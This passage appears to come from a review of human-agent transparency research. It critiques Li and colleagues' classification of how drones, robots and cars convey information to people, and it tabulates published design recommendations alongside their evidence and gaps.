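- **How it reaches the person:** through sight, hearing or touch.

This gives 27 combinations, and the researchers illustrate three of them. A delivery drone beeps as it descends, to alert people nearby. A workshop robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the robot is ready for the two of them to start drilling together. A car projects two routes onto the road, with the time and cost of each, so that the driver can accept or overrule the car's suggestion.

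The map is useful as a checklist. A team that plots its messages might notice that all of them are visual, or that none concerns the agent's long-term goal. The map could also help researchers describe their displays more precisely than with a label such as "high transparency".

However, the classification can be as ambiguous as the SAT levels it draws on. Li and colleagues place the robot's vibration under reasoning, but a signal that the robot is ready seems to describe its current state. They also call the second dimension "when", although it mainly concerns how far into the future a message's content extends. A message about an immediate action could appear before the action, during it or only on request, and the Army report's advice depends on that choice.

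The paper also makes recommendations, such as giving more detail during planning and less during action, and reducing detail as operators gain expertise. These are plausible, but the researchers report no experiment comparing designs that follow them with designs that don't. They also advise adding transparency only up to the point where it improves calibrated trust, but don't say how to find that point. They claim that a combination of message and channel can often move from a warehouse to healthcare with little change. That needs testing too, since a beep that stands out in a warehouse could easily go unnoticed among hospital alarms.

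### The recommendations and their evidence

| Recommendation | Basis | Conditions | Counter-evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the reason for a recommendation (Lyons and colleagues) | Experiment: trust ratings from 13 commercial pilots | Choosing landing sites for several aircraft | Higher trust may not mean better decisions; in several student experiments, reasons did not help people reject bad advice |
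| Show reasons and predictions, but test uncertainty first (suggested by Stowers and colleagues' results) | Experiment, without significance tests | Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles | Mercado's students rejected more bad advice when they saw uncertainty |
| Show stages of information processing, within existing displays if possible (van de Merwe and colleagues) | Review of 17 experiments | Responding to proposals or supervising | Navigators took longer when they saw reasoning; no clean test of display location |
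| Meet set levels of transparency for each group (Winfield and colleagues) | Expert judgement | Any autonomous system | Levels do not predict operator performance |
| Use opaque displays by default, with transparency on demand or in selected phases (Vogl and colleagues) | One experiment with 24 Army aviators, plus judgement | Four desktop tasks at once; a panel about workload | Averages conflict with the conclusions; on-demand and phase-based displays untested |
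| Ask before taking over a task (Vogl and colleagues) | Same experiment, with clearer results | The operator has time to answer | Emergencies may leave no time to ask |
| Adapt the display to estimated trust and workload (Akash and colleagues) | Computed model, then tests on 197 online workers | A robot that is right 70% of the time, with immediate feedback | Results fell between those of fixed displays; no test against random switching |
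| Plan what to convey, over what time span and through which sense (Li and colleagues) | Theory and worked examples | Early design of any agent that works near or with people | No experimental comparison |
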